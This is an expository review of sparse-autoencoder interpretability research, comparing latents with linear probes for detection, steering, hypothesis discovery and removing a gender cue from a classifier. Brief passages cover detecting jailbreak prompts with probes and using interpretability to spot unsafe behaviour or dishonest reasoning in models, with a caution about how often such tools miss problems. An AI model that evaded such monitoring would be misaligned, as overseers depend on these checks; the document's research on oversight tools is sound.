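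The methods that were better at detection were not better at steering. For example, the linear probe was one of the best at detection but steered worse than the latents did.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues focused on detection and looked for conditions that would favour dictionaries. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes and compared it with five methods that used the activations directly.

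Latents can't contain more information about a text than the activations they come from, so with plenty of data there is little reason to expect probes trained on latents to outperform probes trained on activations. Latents might still help when data is scarce or flawed, because they already separate the activations into meaningful parts, which could help a probe learn from a few examples or ignore bad ones. The experiments therefore also included probes with as few as two training examples, very unequal classes, incorrect labels, or test data that differed from the training data.

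A researcher can usually choose the best method for a task by trying several on held-out data. The study therefore tested whether adding latent-based probes to the available methods improved the final result. With plenty of data, the selection procedure chose latent-based probes for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance fell slightly. Adding them did not meaningfully improve average performance when data was scarce or classes were unequal. In direct comparisons, they did worse than an ordinary probe when labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data.

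A latent that detects a concept reliably in one language can miss it in another. A latent for mentions of living rooms detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations its AUC fell to 0.64, because it did not activate on the French phrase at all. The latent for the Golden Gate Bridge worked in several languages, but evidently one can't assume this of other latents without testing them.

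How well latents perform by comparison also depends on the strength of the competing methods. An earlier Anthropic study reported a small advantage for latents on one dataset, using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, latents won on about 20% of tasks, up from 2%. But the share fell to about 9% when they also let the ordinary probe use the whole text and learn which tokens to attend to.

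Newer autoencoder designs did not clearly improve probe performance. Across eight types released between October 2023 and December 2024, the upward trend was too small to be statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes its results as "substantially more negative" than those the team had posted a few months earlier, and warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness.

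Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether dictionaries help to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with new jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards). Linear probes worked better and took little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders "for the moment". The company still released Gemma Scope 2 that December, so it had not abandoned the tools. The two negative results are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

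### Does choosing better latents close the gap?

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench was unfair to dictionaries because it relied on poor descriptions of their latents. They labelled latents with posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post by topic. For each latent and tag, they measured how well the latent's activity predicted the tag. They then discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts, kept only latents with a noticeable effect on the model's output, and selected the 50 best latent-tag pairs.

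With labels from several forums, these latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as the LoRA baseline in AxBench, though prompting was still better. Surprisingly, leaving out the check on the model's output made little difference, so latents that predicted a tag well could usually make the model write about it. Tuning the strength of each latent separately is unlikely to explain the improvement over AxBench, since Wu and colleagues also report choosing a strength for each concept.

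The result shows that dictionaries contain some latents that steer well. But someone who needs to change a particular concept can't choose the 50 best matches from a forum. Jørgensen and Hansen also suspect that their minimum of 50 posts favoured popular topics, which are more likely to have latents. Their method also needs labelled text, which is enough to train a probe. They describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to a model and consider it more useful for checking a latent's label than for controlling a product.

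Researchers who have labelled examples of a named concept can usually find out if a dictionary has no good latent for it, and switch to a method that works better anyway. If they have no labelled examples, or only examples that differ from the cases they care about, a latent like the one for living rooms may fail without their noticing.

### Discovering what nobody specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that these negative results come from using features for detection and steering, when features are better suited to discovery. In detection and steering, someone supplies the concept at the start, while in discovery the researcher is trying to find it. A researcher may know what surprise is, for example, without knowing that it predicts how many people click on a headline.

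Movva and others developed a method for finding concepts in text that predict an outcome. It trains a dictionary on vectors that each represent a whole text, selects the latents that best predict that outcome, and has a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks". The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. A similar study of human ratings of chatbot answers found that people often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject ones that emphasised environmental sustainability.

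An unreliable latent does less harm here because researchers can check the concept without it. A latent that activates on only half of the headlines about protests may still suggest the hypothesis that mentioning protests affects clicks. Researchers can then label every headline directly and count the clicks, so the latent's errors don't affect the result. If ten concepts affect an outcome and the dictionary reveals six, researchers have learned about those six and would be wrong only if they concluded that there were no others.

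This account of why incompleteness matters less for discovery is convincing, but it has limits. Searching through thousands of latents will turn up some that fit the data by chance, so researchers need to check their findings on fresh data. Dictionaries also favour common concepts, so they reveal a biased sample. Finally, it is easier to confirm that a concept predicts clicks than to confirm that a language model uses it.

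Simpler methods can lead to discoveries too. Kantamneni and colleagues used a latent to notice that a standard grammar dataset labelled many ungrammatical sentences as correct. In another dataset, meant for telling human writing from ChatGPT's, a latent that fired mainly on punctuation led them to notice that the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. An ordinary probe also revealed both problems. But the latent for bad grammar was considerably more accurate than the probe on the mislabelled sentences, and a dictionary can separate several influences that a single probe would combine.

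Peng and colleagues cite some positive results for dictionaries on named concepts, and they don't claim that dictionaries are useless for this purpose. They also acknowledge that someone who thinks the most important problems involve known concepts could accept their whole argument and still see little reason to work on dictionaries.

### Removing a gender cue from a classifier

In an experiment called SHIFT, which combined discovery with control, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on professional biographies to tell professors from nurses. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. The researchers wanted it to use only profession, without showing it any female professors or male nurses.

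The researchers first identified the latents that contributed to the classifier's answers. A person then read the descriptions and top examples of each latent and decided whether it was relevant to the profession. The researchers removed the irrelevant ones, which were mostly related to gender, and in one version then retrained the classifier. They tested the result on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The procedure removed almost all of the classifier's dependence on gender, and most of the improvement came before any retraining.

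One comparison repeated the procedure with neurons instead of latents. Another tested the human judgements by using gender labels from the balanced set, which the main method did not have, to find and remove the 55 latents that contributed most to predicting gender. The person's choices worked about as well, so the latents were understandable enough for someone to pick out the harmful ones without the labels.

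Others have since applied the idea more widely. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), removing latents made biased classifiers more accurate for both Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B. The Gemma dictionaries reached an average of 85% of their final score after a tenth of their training. Gender is a very common concept in text, so this task probably doesn't require a nearly full dictionary.

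Some evidence still suggests that missing latents matter. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the task with dictionaries specialised for rare concepts, using labels instead of a person to choose what to remove. Accuracy for the lowest-scoring group (such as male nurses) was 12.5% higher than with general dictionaries. The extra latents accounted for part of what the general dictionaries had left in their reconstruction error. So removing every gender latent in a dictionary can still leave some information about gender in the reconstruction error.

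SHIFT remains a common baseline, used for example in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026). But the much simpler method of deleting gendered words from the biographies also does well on this task. This makes SHIFT weaker evidence that anyone needs a dictionary, although the experiment still shows that people can use one to find and remove an unwanted cue. Deleting words would be harder if the cue were something like a confident tone, which no short list of words identifies.

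### What should the research aim for?

Researchers disagree about what these results mean for the field, partly because they have different goals. Barez and colleagues distinguish six orientations, including an "ambitious" one that seeks complete mechanistic understanding and a "pragmatic" one that seeks useful safety interventions and judges them on proxy tasks.

The strongest reason to seek a nearly complete account of a model is to rule concepts out, because without one, a search that finds nothing can't be very reassuring. And the failure of one tool doesn't show that such an account is impossible. Parameter decomposition, for example, may get closer, though so far it has worked only on small models.

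Pragmatists reply that a tool should be shown to work on a real problem. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that if dictionaries improve our understanding of models, they should also improve performance on tasks where success is hard to fake. Applying this standard has exposed several weak results, but it could also lead researchers to undervalue discovery, because the easiest tasks to score are those where someone already knows the answer, and probes do well on these. Success on a proxy task may also not carry over to the real problem it stands for.

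A third group doubts that activations consist of separate features. If concepts often form curves, as Bhalla and colleagues argue, a wider dictionary may list more fragments without giving a more complete description. Partly random dictionaries also score well, which adds to the doubt. A lack of separate features would be a serious problem for reverse engineering and for arguments from absence, but it matters less for a latent that has been tested as a detector. Shi and colleagues conclude that, despite the documented failures, recovered features are useful for detection and intervention in particular settings.

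These positions overlap in practice, since researchers can use partial tools now and still look for better ones. Anthropic says its own work has moved from mapping models' internal mechanisms to applying its methods to real models to understand why they behave as they do. It says its techniques now describe models' inner workings in plain language, making unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning easier to detect. The recent work it highlights includes training Claude to translate its own activations into text, so the claim doesn't rest on dictionaries alone. An incomplete tool can make problems easier to detect, and Anthropic claims no more than that. To claim that a model has no such problems because the tools found none, a developer would also need to know how often the tools miss them.
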